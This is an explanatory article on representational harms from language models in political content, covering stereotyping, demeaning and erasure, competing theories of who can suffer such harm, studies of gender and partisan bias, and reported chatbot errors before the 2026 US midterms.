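# Representational harms from language models in political content

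## What representational harm means, and how it differs from unfair decisions and factual errors

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. People ask these chatbots about politics, including who is standing for election, what a party wants and what sort of person leads it. The way the answers portray people or groups can itself do harm. Researchers call this *representational harm*, as distinct from harm done by what a system gives or denies people.

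Many Americans use chatbots to search for information, but far fewer use them to look up election information. About half of American adults told the Pew Research Center in 2026 that they use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). In a late-October Pew survey, 8% of US voters said they had used chatbots to look up election information (Wilkins, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*).

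Representational harm is closely related to three other kinds of harm. An *allocative harm* occurs when a system unfairly distributes a resource or opportunity, such as a loan or a job interview. A *quality-of-service harm* occurs when a system works worse for one group than for another. An *accuracy harm* comes from a false statement of fact.

An invented case helps distinguish representational harm from unfair decisions and factual errors. Ilse Marrow leads the Harbour Party. One chatbot answer about her includes a 2014 fraud conviction, though she has never been convicted of anything. Another describes her as "shrill, like most women in her party". When a voter asks for the candidates in Marrow's district, the list omits her. A foundation uses the same model to score grant applications, and the model gives hers a lower score than an equally good application from someone else.

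### Where the associations come from

A model can produce the "shrill" remark without any programmer intending it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model adjusts its internal numbers to predict the next word across a huge body of text. If "shrill" appears near the names of women politicians more often than near men's, the model predicts better by giving the word a higher probability after a woman's name. The result is an *association*, a tendency to link a name or group with a trait regardless of what the text given to the model contains.

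Models learn stereotyped associations early in training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared these associations in several models, including the small open model Pythia 1B, with how often the stereotyped word pairs occur together in each model's own training text. The match between the two rose quickly near the start of training, as the models also improved on a standard word-prediction test. The researchers conjecture that models learn stereotypes as frequent word patterns, along with grammar and idiom. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the evidence is a correlation and does not prove the mechanism.

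For politicians there is direct evidence from an older generation of models. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) collected the adjectives and verbs that models generated around politicians' names, then computed how strongly each word went with each gender. The measure was pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, gender) = log [ p(word, gender) / ( p(word) × p(gender) ) ]

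The measure is zero when a word and a gender occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they occur together more often. Words associated with women included "hysterical", "fragile", "blonde" and "lovely", while adjectives for men tended to describe political beliefs, such as "fascist" and "bolshevik". However, adjectives about emotion were more often negative for men than for women. The study covered 250,000 politicians, seven languages and six model architectures, all of them plain text predictors rather than chatbots. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), which reprints the study, notes that the results varied strongly by language and that larger models were not significantly more biased than smaller ones.

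Today's chatbots have also gone through *instruction tuning*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. Developers train the model on example requests with good answers, and then usually have people rate its outputs and train it towards the ones they prefer. This can greatly change its output on political questions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed three model families, before and after tuning, on an ideology scale derived from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. On the 2022 scale, the tuned models clustered around −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat at −3.06. On the 2024 scale, they fell between −1.84 and −2.66, with the average strong Democrat at −2.53. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) likewise found untuned models near the neutral point and their tuned versions to the left of it.

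Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, put more weight on the earlier stage. They classified the political leaning of samples from open models' training data. Every dataset leaned left, and the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' stances, in most cases before any tuning. Both results can be true. An untuned model's stances may vary with those in its data from issue to issue but average out near the centre, and tuning may then shift them all to the left.

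Neither result is about traits, though. A model's answer on gun control is separate from how likely it is to put "shrill" beside a woman's name, and *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* found that later training stages largely preserved the link between stereotyped associations and the original text. So an assistant could refuse to say whether Marrow is shrill when a user asks outright, but still give her the shriller lines in another user's short story about a parliamentary debate.

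### How the term arose

In 2017, Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, presented *The Problem With Bias* with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach at the conference of SIGCIS, a society for the history of computing. The subtitle contrasted "allocative" with "representational" harms. Crawford presented the distinction to machine-learning researchers the same year in a keynote called "The Trouble with Bias".

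Fairness research at that point dealt mostly with decisions, such as who gets a mortgage or whom a court holds before trial. Crawford objected that this left out systems that "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*. Her main example came from Latanya Sweeney, who had shown in 2013 that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who searches for an applicant's name may see the advertisement and turn the applicant down, which is an allocative harm. But Crawford held that the link between Black names and crime does harm even when no employer sees the advertisement.

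The contrast also had a practical basis. Researchers had been measuring harms that were easy to measure, such as a refused loan, which happens on a particular day and can be counted. A portrayal does harm slowly, through attitudes and beliefs, and is harder to formalise or track, according to Packt Hub's summary of the talk.

Crawford went further and argued that the biases that cause representational harm are at the root of all allocative harm, according to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018). The claim seems too strong to hold for all allocative harm. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for testing systems, points out that a system can treat people unfairly because its data contain too few examples of them, even if no prejudice was involved. Marrow's grant score might be low because the model handles her region's dialect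 badly.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) did the most to clarify the vocabulary. It reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and compared the harms that motivated them with the harms their techniques addressed. Allocative harm motivated 30 papers, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Stereotyping motivated 50, and 58 proposed techniques to address it. About one paper in six named a representational harm but justified studying it by the allocative harm it might later cause, usually in résumé filtering, and often did not measure that later harm. Blodgett and colleagues recommended that researchers treat representational harms "as harmful in their own right", since language helps social hierarchies persist.

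The survey included papers on social bias but excluded those on media bias, so it left out work on slanted political coverage. The vocabulary of representational harm developed around groups defined by characteristics such as race and gender, and applying it to a party leader stretches it a little.

### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure

Most accounts divide representational harm into three forms. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful definitions, treating a system's outputs as acts performed with words.

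*Stereotyping* treats the members of a group as alike and as set apart from others by some trait. Corvi and colleagues add that the trait must serve as a sign of genuine membership. "Real Harbour people don't own cars" is a political example, since it treats all Harbour supporters as alike and implies that one who owns a car is not quite a real supporter. Corvi and colleagues also count flattering and neutral generalisations, such as "Harbour voters are the thoughtful ones". *StereoDetect* (2025) draws on social psychology to explain why praise is included, noting that even a kind stereotype may steer people who encounter it into behaving as it predicts.

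*Demeaning* means describing a person or group in a way that lowers their standing. "Harbour voters are sheep" does this by likening people to animals. It sets Harbour voters apart from everyone else without saying what someone must be like to count as a true Harbour voter. Corvi and colleagues use this difference to distinguish demeaning from stereotyping.

*Erasure* leaves a group out, or describes it as if it did not differ from others. A chatbot that is asked about the country's parties and names only the two largest erases smaller parties such as Harbour. A chatbot that says "Harbour and the Greens are basically the same party" also erases Harbour, because it removes a difference that matters to the people in both parties. Erasure is the hardest form of representational harm to detect because there may be no offending sentence.

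### Sorting the four outputs

The fraud conviction is an accuracy harm. It is false and could lose Marrow an election, and it involves no stereotype, since nothing in the sentence concerns women or Harbour members. Whether it also demeans her depends on the definition. It lowers her standing, but Corvi and colleagues reserve "demeaning" for cases in which a person suffers as a member of a group, and a one-off invention about Marrow doesn't meet that condition. But if the same model invented convictions more often for Harbour politicians than for others, the pattern would indicate an association between the party and crime, even though each sentence was an ordinary falsehood.

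"Shrill, like most women in her party" both stereotypes and demeans. It groups Marrow with women, and with Harbour women in particular, and "shrill" is a word people seldom apply to men. There is no agreed test for shrillness, so a fact-checker would struggle to say whether the description is accurate. That is a good practical reason to keep representational harm separate from accuracy, because much damaging description can't be checked at all.

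A true sentence can still stereotype. Suppose that 60% of Harbour's voters hold a university degree, compared with 40% of the whole electorate. "Harbour voters are graduates" is then loosely true as a generalization. But it hides the two in five who have no degree, and a user who later meets a Harbour-voting bricklayer will think he is unusual. *StereoDetect* lists this masking of individuals and of a group's internal diversity among the harms of stereotyping. "Six in ten Harbour voters have a degree" gives the same information and does much less harm.

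Not every unflattering association is a wrong. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) gives the example of a system that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy. This association may be acceptable as a description of the present economy, and even useful to someone designing a policy to change it. Removing the association could lead to loans for people who then lack the support to repay them. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that reports a party's real corruption convictions does nothing wrong, even though it links the party with corruption.

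The missing name is primarily a case of erasure, but it also fits nearly every other category. A list that is presented as complete but omits a candidate is false, which is an accuracy harm. It is also an allocation harm to the voter under Fairlearn's definition, which covers withholding information as well as resources and opportunities. If the chatbot regularly drops small parties, their supporters get a worse ballot guide than supporters of large ones, which is a difference in quality of service. The classification of this last harm has changed in the literature. Blodgett and colleagues counted differences in performance between groups as representational harms, while Fairlearn and the linguist Emily Bender, in her teaching slides, list quality of service separately. Both add that the classes are not mutually exclusive, which seems sensible.

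The low grant score is an allocative harm because Marrow loses money, though she may never learn what the model associated with her name. Chien and Danks describe the reverse case, in which an algorithm labels an applicant a credit risk but the applicant gets the loan anyway. The applicant loses no resource but may think worse of themselves. In Marrow's case, the equivalent would be the foundation paying her the grant while her file contains a paragraph calling her erratic, which an audit of payments would not detect.

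### Real errors of fact

In the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI products caused many accuracy harms that didn't involve portraying anyone. In the largest study, a contractor for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI products common voter questions across 63 close races, worded exactly as people type them into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained false or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

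Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the research used its programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with its answers on the web and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting.

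The *Washington Post* examined 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. In one guide for a Missouri resident, ChatGPT included a Senate race that wasn't taking place. According to Wilkins's account of the test, chatbots given an exact address failed to find the congressional district 48% of the time, and when they named one, it was wrong 22% of the time.

States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found fewer errors than the nonprofit's study. In its first round of questions, in late 2025, error rates were 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT. In the second, in early 2026, neither made any verifiable errors, although their answers were often incomplete. Part of the gap comes from the choice of products, because Claude and Copilot, which States United did not test, produced three quarters of the clear errors in the nonprofit's study. The choice of products doesn't explain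 ChatGPT's error rate of one in ten in that study, but different questions and a stricter treatment of outdated answers may.

A wrong registration deadline harms anyone who relies on it, whether or not they are a Harbour voter, but it doesn't portray anyone. The nonprofit's study also found a clear quality-of-service harm. When asked in Spanish about voting, the products refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An average error rate would hide this difference.

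The case of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, is closer to Marrow's false conviction. On 30 October 2025, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a Google language model intended for developers. Asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma had produced a story of sexual misconduct involving a state trooper during a 1987 campaign, with links to supposedly supporting news articles. Her campaign was actually in 1998, neither the accusation nor the trooper existed, and the links led to error pages or unrelated articles. At a Senate hearing the day before she sent the letter, Blackburn raised a similar invention about the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. A Google vice-president replied that "hallucinations", fluent outputs with no basis in fact, were a known problem that the company was working hard to reduce.

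Google then withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, from Outlook Business, reports that Google said non-developers had been asking the model factual questions, a use it had not intended, and that it kept Gemma available to developers through its programming interface. Blackburn objected in a second letter, which her office published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). She wrote that Google had called such outputs unavoidable in all language models, but that Gemini, Google's main model, produced no fabrications when given the same question.

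Blackburn made two charges that need different evidence. The first, that Gemma fabricated an allegation against her, concerns accuracy harm, and the output she quoted is enough to support it. She also alleged a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures", which would make the harm representational as well. As evidence of this pattern, her first letter gave two cases, both concerning conservatives, and no comparison. A *name-swap test*, which changes only the politician named in a text and records how the output changes, could check for such bias. Testers would ask the same question about senators of both parties many times and count the fabrications. If the rates were equal, the model would still be dangerous, but it would have no partisan tilt. Her point about Gemini is fair, but it concerns whether Google could have prevented the answer and doesn't show whether a Democrat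 would have fared better.

### Leaders, parties and voters

A *political stereotype* is an overgeneralised picture of a party, its leaders or its voters, and it matters which of these a sentence describes. Suppose Harbour's congress narrowly passes a motion to cut the army's budget. "Harbour wants a smaller army" describes the party as an organisation, and anybody can check it against the motion. "Harbour voters despise soldiers" is about several hundred thousand people, many of whom chose the party for its policy on rail fares. "Marrow is soft on defence" is about one leader, who may have voted against the motion.

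A model could produce all three sentences from a single association between the word "Harbour" and hostility to the military, but checking them takes different evidence. A reader can check the claim about the leader against votes and speeches, and the claim about the party against its programme, which the party can change at its next congress. The only fair evidence about voters is a survey, which shows a range of opinion that a sentence beginning "Harbour voters are" leaves out.

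The definitions of representational harm fit a party's voters best, because voters are a large group of people who can feel insulted and whose neighbours may come to think less of them. They fit a leader when a description disparages her as a member of a group, as "shrill, like most women in her party" does. They fit the party organisation least well. It has a reputation and can lose votes, but it has no feelings to hurt, and people in a democracy are expected to criticise it.

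## Two views on whether parties and politicians can suffer this harm

A chatbot that calls Ilse Marrow "shrill, like most women in her party" harms her as a woman. Whether it could also harm her as the leader of Harbour, or harm Harbour's voters as Harbour voters, depends on what makes a portrayal harmful. On the *hierarchy view*, a portrayal does representational harm by helping to keep one group of people below another. A sexist description easily meets this standard, but a jibe at a political party may not. On the *distortion view*, anyone whom a model misrepresents can suffer the harm, and so can the people it misleads.

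### How the hierarchy view works

Corvi and colleagues at Microsoft Research give a detailed version of the hierarchy view. They start from speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin observed that people do things by speaking, such as promising or giving orders. His theory separates an utterance's wording, its purpose and its real-world effects. The stock example, "Can you pass the salt?", is worded as a question about someone's abilities, but its purpose is to request the salt. One effect might be that someone passes it.

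Purpose normally means what the speaker intends. Corvi and colleagues hold that language models have no intentions, so they look at how a human reader understands the output. Readers interpret a chatbot's sentences by the same conventions they use for other people's, so an output can work as an insult even though nobody meant it as one.

An output causes representational harm when it entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some people more power, status, resources or opportunities than others. This happens as soon as the system produces the output, because each repetition strengthens the hierarchy slightly. Readers' beliefs or feelings can change at the same time or later.

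Mentioning a hierarchy isn't enough to entrench it. "Women ministers often face abuse" brings gender to mind without supporting any ranking. To entrench the ranking, an output must also do at least one of four things:

- present it as right ("Men make better ministers")
- give a reason for it ("Women are too emotional to govern")
- encourage people to act on it ("Keep women out of the cabinet")
- redraw it, for example by denying that one of the groups exists

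The acts that have this effect are stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Stereotyping can raise or lower a group's standing, while demeaning and erasure only lower it.

Demeaning and stereotyping are harder to separate in practice than by definition. Corvi and colleagues list "They're not a real [social group member]" as a form of demeaning. A political version would be "Republican in name only", a common insult among American conservatives. But the insult is entirely about who counts as an authentic member, which they define as a feature of stereotyping.

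### "Republicans are rich"

Suppose a chatbot writes "Republicans are rich" in an answer about American voters. The sentence generalises without "some" or "most". Its purpose is to describe, and the description looks like a stereotype. It treats Republicans as alike, sets them apart from Democrats and makes wealth a mark of the typical Republican, so that a Republican on the minimum wage seems out of place.

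The sentence's effects are harder to judge, because it isn't obvious which hierarchy it entrenches. It mentions differences in income but doesn't clearly support that hierarchy, since it doesn't present the rich as better people or poverty as deserved. It could also affect how readers rank the parties. A reader who resents the rich may think less of Republicans, while one who admires wealth may think more of them. If parties don't form a harmful hierarchy, neither change matters, and the sentence has the form of a stereotype but does no representational harm.

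Corvi and colleagues don't discuss parties, but their account could cover them. They separate hierarchies that are "broadly experienced", such as those of race, gender and religion, from narrower ones, such as rankings of sports teams, universities and interest groups. They say portrayals that entrench the narrower hierarchies can still do representational harm, which they call "non-fairness-related". Anyone who designs a test has to decide whether to include this kind of harm.

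They give several reasons why the narrower hierarchies may matter less. The rankings tend to be less stable, and their benefits differ from person to person. People usually join the groups by choice, and the groups have no history of systematic exclusion from power and opportunity. An insult is also less likely to cause both social and psychological harm.

Parties fit this description fairly well in a country where power changes hands. An American can switch party by changing a registration form, and Republicans and Democrats have each spent long periods in power. The description fits badly where one party has ruled for decades and people can lose their jobs for supporting the opposition. It also fits badly where party support follows religion or ethnicity. In Northern Ireland, the main unionist parties draw most of their votes from Protestants and the main nationalist parties from Catholics,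 so a sneer at a party's voters can also demean a religious community.

A deeper reason to treat parties differently from genders is that party should affect who gets power. Corvi and colleagues object to hierarchies of race and gender because, in a just world, these factors would not affect who gets power or resources. Voting against Marrow because she leads Harbour is an intended use of an election, unlike voting against her because she is a woman. This reasoning applies only to public office. A landlord who turns away Harbour voters treats them unfairly, since their politics has nothing to do with whether they pay the rent. The hierarchy view therefore applies more readily to a party's voters than to the leaders and organisations that compete for power.

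### A woman minister

Suppose Marrow becomes defence minister and a chatbot writes, "Marrow is too emotional for defence, as women always are." This is clearly a representational harm, because the sentence generalises about women and gives a reason for keeping them out of a powerful post. Marrow's own power doesn't excuse it, because it insults her as a woman, and women as a group have less power than men.

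If the chatbot writes only "Marrow is too emotional for defence", then by Corvi and colleagues' reasoning it has insulted one minister, perhaps accurately, but hasn't stereotyped women. They discuss two similar sentences, "Sally is terrible at math" and "She is stupid and worthless". FairPrism, a dataset of AI outputs with human ratings, treats both as somewhat stereotyping. Corvi and colleagues disagree, because neither sentence ties the insult to the person's being a woman, and they don't think the word "she" is enough. They call the result a "harm of individual characterization", like name-calling within a family or a workplace.

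That is a serious limitation when the subject is politicians. A model could describe one in five women ministers as emotional and only one in fifty men, without ever generalising about women. Each sentence would pass on its own, although the pattern would be sexist. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrate on particular outputs rather than distributions. Researchers have to compare descriptions of many politicians to find such a pattern.

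### How models portray women in politics

Models learn from people, and people describe women politicians differently from men. *Feminist voices, partisan networks* (2026), a study of members of the European Parliament on social media, reviews earlier research in which women politicians drew more comment on their looks, clothes and private lives than on their political opinions. Some of the difference is not hostile. Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2022), in *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, collected 10 million comments and looked for seemingly kind forms of sexism as well as open misogyny.

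Karolina Stańczak and colleagues report similar patterns in *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models*. The language models they tested associated "hysterical" with women and "bolshevik" with men. The researchers took politicians' names and genders from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. The English list had about 206,000 men, 45,000 women and 66 people of other genders, a group too small to draw conclusions about. They had each model fill in a blank next to a name alone, because the wording of a full sentence could influence the answer. Spanish, for instance, has two verbs for "to be", which go with different adjectives.

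"Divorced" had an association score of 1.5 with women and −2.4 with men. If the scores use natural logarithms, the word was about fifty times as common among the words for women as among those for men. "Bolshevik" was about 25 times as common among the words for men. Stańczak and colleagues point out that an association need not be harmful. "Pregnant" naturally goes with women, but linking women with "fragile" may do harm.

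They also sorted the words by tone, and the English models appeared to favour women. In the baseline estimate, 39% of the adjectives most typical of men were negative, compared with 28% for women. But the positive words for women included "beautiful", "lovely" and "sweet", while those for men included "bold", "independent" and "renowned". Corvi and colleagues count reducing people to their looks, or to a flattering trait, as a form of demeaning, so words that raise a woman's score on a test of tone can still belittle her as a politician.

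The gender difference in tone also depended on the language. Multilingual models described women more positively than men in English but less positively in Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, and showed no clear difference in Chinese. The paper's statements about French contradict each other.

Since the models predate today's chatbots, these results are mainly of historical interest. The words most typical of women also included "translucent" and "stormy", which suggests a lot of noise.

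No published study seems to have repeated the exercise with current chatbots. The nearest successor, *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025), tested models' guesses about politicians instead of their descriptions of them. It gave five models speeches from the European Parliament and asked whether a man or a woman had spoken. Men gave 59% of the speeches, so a model could score 59% by always answering "male". The five models scored between 60% and 65%. The small open model LLaMA-3.2-3B mistook 71% of the women for men, but only 18% of the men for women. GPT-4o's mistakes were spread much more evenly between men and women.

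Yang and colleagues then asked the models to predict how each speaker had voted, changing only the speaker's stated gender between prompts. Mistral Large predicted 78% of votes correctly when the prompt described every speaker as a man, and 71% when it described them all as women. GPT-4o's results hardly changed. So a gender label alone can make some models worse at working out a politician's position. That could matter to a voter who asks what Marrow stands for, although it doesn't show that the model would describe her in sexist terms.

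*ParlAI Vote* (2025) examines models' explanations for their guesses about a speaker's gender. The models often treated firm or technical language as male. They also tended to assign speeches on economic regulation, migration and geopolitics to men, and speeches on human rights to women. A model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached an answer, but the guesses themselves also show a link between topic and gender. For the keyword "women's rights", all 33 guesses in the analysis were "female".

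The evidence on how chatbots describe women is better outside politics. Stanford University (2025) summarises a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT wrote résumés for invented people and made the women younger and less experienced than the men. If a chatbot did the same in a candidate's biography, it would be a harm on both views. The study does not show that chatbots treat candidates this way, though, and one large audit found that models gave women politicians higher scores than men.

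### How the distortion view works

Chien and Danks object to how most researchers define representational harm. They surveyed the definitions in use and found that nearly all referred to observable behaviour, such as demeaning language or discrimination. In their view, the harm is a change in what people think or feel that may leave somebody worse off, and behaviour is only evidence of it. The harm need not involve a group with low standing, and they warn of harms to "minority and majority groups alike".

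In their main example, a user asked ChatGPT for famous football stars, and its list began with Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo and Neymar and included no women. A girl who reads that answer might stop thinking of football as a possible career, and a man might come to see it as a men's game, even though the answer insulted nobody. An answer about great party leaders could similarly affect who thinks of standing for election.

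The same reasoning applies to a party's voters. Suppose a chatbot says "Harbour voters despise soldiers", and an army sergeant who votes Harbour reads it. He may start to hide his politics, and his colleagues may trust him less if they learn how he votes. Another reader, who has never met a Harbour voter, may decide to avoid them. The chatbot has misrepresented the sergeant and misled the other reader, and on the distortion view it has harmed both. This holds whether Harbour is in government or has two seats.

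On Chien and Danks's account, a chatbot's output does no representational harm if nobody believes it and nobody is upset by it. They stress that people think critically about what they read. Corvi and colleagues call the two accounts complementary, because theirs classifies what systems do and Chien and Danks's classifies what happens to people. The classifications are compatible, but the two groups would still disagree about whether a sexist stereotype does harm if every reader dismisses it, since Corvi and colleagues hold that it entrenches a hierarchy as soon as it appears.

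A harm in people's minds is hard to measure. Chien and Danks suggest adapting existing psychological questionnaires, such as those on stress or self-esteem, and giving them to users before and after a conversation. They admit that constant surveys would annoy users and bias the results, and that some effects might take years to appear.

Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, measured statements instead of minds, and widened the range of possible victims. They studied ConceptNet and GenericsKB, two large collections of "common sense" statements that developers use to help programs handle everyday knowledge. The 329 groups they examined included occupations as well as nationalities, genders and religions. They counted negative statements as prejudice and positive ones as favouritism. For each group, the scores were:

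prejudice = 100 × (negative statements about the group) / (all statements about the group)

favouritism = 100 × (positive statements about the group) / (all statements about the group)

If a collection had 200 statements about Harbour voters, 30 of them negative and 10 positive, the prejudice score would be 15 and the positive score would be 5. Mehrabi and colleagues also calculated how much the scores varied between groups. If the voters of every party had a prejudice score of 15, the variation would be zero, even though every group suffered prejudice. Using both measures is helpful in politics because a model can be equally unfair to every group.

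"CEO" leaned towards favouritism and "politician" towards prejudice, while "psychologist" had plenty of both. Programs built with ConceptNet showed similar patterns, though they relied on GPT and GPT-2, which are now very old. Mehrabi and colleagues cite Crawford's definition, in which representational harm reinforces the subordination of some groups. Their measure drops that condition in practice, because it also covers chief executives, who are not subordinate in any ordinary sense.

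The result for politicians also depends on an unreliable classifier, which the researchers used to judge whether each statement showed negative regard for a group. When it labelled a statement as prejudiced, human raters agreed only about a third of the time, so some of the statements it counted against politicians may not have been prejudiced.

### Party allegiance as a social identity

On the distortion view, anybody can suffer representational harm, including party supporters. Defenders of the hierarchy view need a further reason to include them. They can draw on political science, where many researchers argue that supporting a party is more like belonging to a community than choosing a product.

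The political scientists Donald Green, Bradley Palmquist and Eric Schickler made this case in *Partisan Hearts and Minds* (2002), where they compared party allegiance to religious affiliation. They argued that people ask themselves which party contains people like them, and often keep the attachment for decades, through changes of leader and policy. The argument draws on the psychologist Henri Tajfel's social identity theory, in which people derive part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to. If that is right, a Harbour supporter who reads that "Harbour voters are sheep" may take it as a remark about themselves.

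Party allegiance also affects how people treat each other outside politics. In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood asked Americans to choose between two school leavers for a scholarship. When the applications hinted at the students' parties, about four in five party supporters chose the student from their own side. Iyengar and Westwood suggest that people feel free to show hostility toward the other party because it is subject to few of the social norms that restrain racial hostility.

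This evidence weakens the comparison with sports teams. Party should have no bearing on who gets a scholarship, and a portrayal that worsens partisan hostility could keep someone from getting one. But Democrats and Republicans both favoured their own side, so the evidence doesn't establish that either group ranks below the other. Sports fans can also feel strongly about their team without being an oppressed group. And many people have no strong attachment to a party, especially where there are several similar ones to choose from.

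The identity argument is therefore a good reason to think that a party's voters can suffer representational harm, but a weaker reason to think that this harm resembles racism or sexism. It gives little reason to think that politicians or the party as an organisation can suffer representational harm.

### Objections and replies

The hierarchy view seems to miss some of the damage that portrayals could do to democratic debate. A chatbot that described every party's voters as fanatics, in equally harsh terms, would put no party below another, so it would entrench no obvious hierarchy. Yet its users might become more afraid of their neighbours and less willing to discuss politics with them.

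Corvi and colleagues partly answer the objection. Su Lin Blodgett's 2021 doctoral thesis lists a reduced ability to take part in public discourse among the representational harms. Corvi and colleagues reclassify it as an effect and argue that researchers can't measure it from a system's outputs alone, but would need to study people's behaviour over time. This advice is sound, but the answer is incomplete because an effect on debate must still involve a harmful hierarchy to count as representational harm in their sense.

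A defender could also say that the damage is real but should be called something else, such as polarisation or misinformation. Keeping a separate term for portrayals that add to a long history of exclusion makes some sense. The risk is that, in practice, a company that tests only for bias by race, gender and other broadly experienced categories may never test what its model says about Harbour voters.

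The distortion view has the opposite problem, since it can count fair criticism as harm. Suppose Harbour's treasurer went to prison for taking bribes, and a chatbot accurately says so. Readers think less of the party, its members feel ashamed, and Mehrabi and colleagues' measure would probably record a negative statement. The chatbot has given a good answer, even though all of these look like signs of harm. Powerful people are also well placed to exploit the idea, and governments have already complained about how chatbots treat their side.

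Chien and Danks reply that one should compare a portrayal with what people are entitled to, not with what they have now. In their example, a system shows only men when a user asks for a computer scientist. If the developer adds women, men lose an advantage they had no right to. Similarly, Harbour's treasurer had no right to a reputation for honesty. Chien and Danks would still call the loss a harm, though a justified one, so a simple count of harms would include it.

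Mehrabi and colleagues can't make the same reply, because their ideal is a collection with neither prejudice nor favouritism. They removed every statement their classifiers marked as positive or negative, then retrained one of the programs on what remained. Human raters judged 60.5% of its new statements to be neutral, up from 55.8%, but the raters' quality score, which reflected whether the statements were valid, fell from 55.8 to 49.9. Chien and Danks oppose this kind of removal and would rather show users several answers, or stories from people the usual accounts leave out.

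Their appeal to what people are entitled to works well for the treasurer, because a court has established what he did, but much less well for words such as "extreme" or "soft on defence". Harbour's supporters may think the party deserves to be called cautious, and its opponents may think it deserves to be called weak. Deciding which description distorts Harbour requires an accurate description for comparison, and the two sides disagree about what that would be.

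## The view that models should treat all political sides alike

One way to avoid this disagreement is to compare how a model treats Harbour with how it treats Harbour's rivals, instead of looking for the accurate description of Harbour. If a chatbot calls Harbour "extreme", it should use the same word for any party whose programme is equally far from the centre. If it will write a joke about Marrow, it should write one about the prime minister. This *equal-treatment view* doesn't depend on whether Harbour voters are an oppressed group.

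### The case for equal treatment

Chatbot companies are prominent supporters of this view. They have a commercial interest in it, since they sell to people of every party, but they also give reasons of principle. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) argues that a model fails to respect users' independence if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments. OpenAI puts more weight on trust, arguing that people can't learn from a tool they suspect of taking sides.

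Some evidence supports the point about trust. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors showed people chatbot answers on contentious topics. Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-wing lean, and more users trusted the models when the models were prompted to be neutral, as Harrison (2025) reports. But people may trust an answer because it is bland.

Supporters of equal treatment can accept that a social hierarchy disadvantages women in politics and still object to a company deciding which parties deserve gentler handling. A rule that mocking the government matters less than mocking the opposition would need rewriting after every change of government, and many users would see it as partisan from the start.

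Anthropic wants Claude to pass an "ideological Turing test", which means describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. If the test were also applied to descriptions of voters, it would rule out "Harbour voters despise soldiers", since few Harbour voters would recognise themselves in it.

To get this behaviour, Anthropic puts instructions on political neutrality in the system prompt, the text that a model receives before a conversation begins. It also uses "character training", which rewards the model for answers that match a written list of traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to give information about controversial subjects, including political parties, without taking sides.

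### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. OpenAI took 100 topics from the main American parties' platforms and from cultural disputes, then wrote five versions of a question on each. One version is neutral, two lean mildly left or right, and two are emotionally charged. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization".

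A *model judge*, a language model that rates the outputs of another, then marks each answer. OpenAI used a version of GPT-5 and told it to look for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the political stance in the question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
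- refusing a political question without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, scored above zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for measuring how biased any one model is. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

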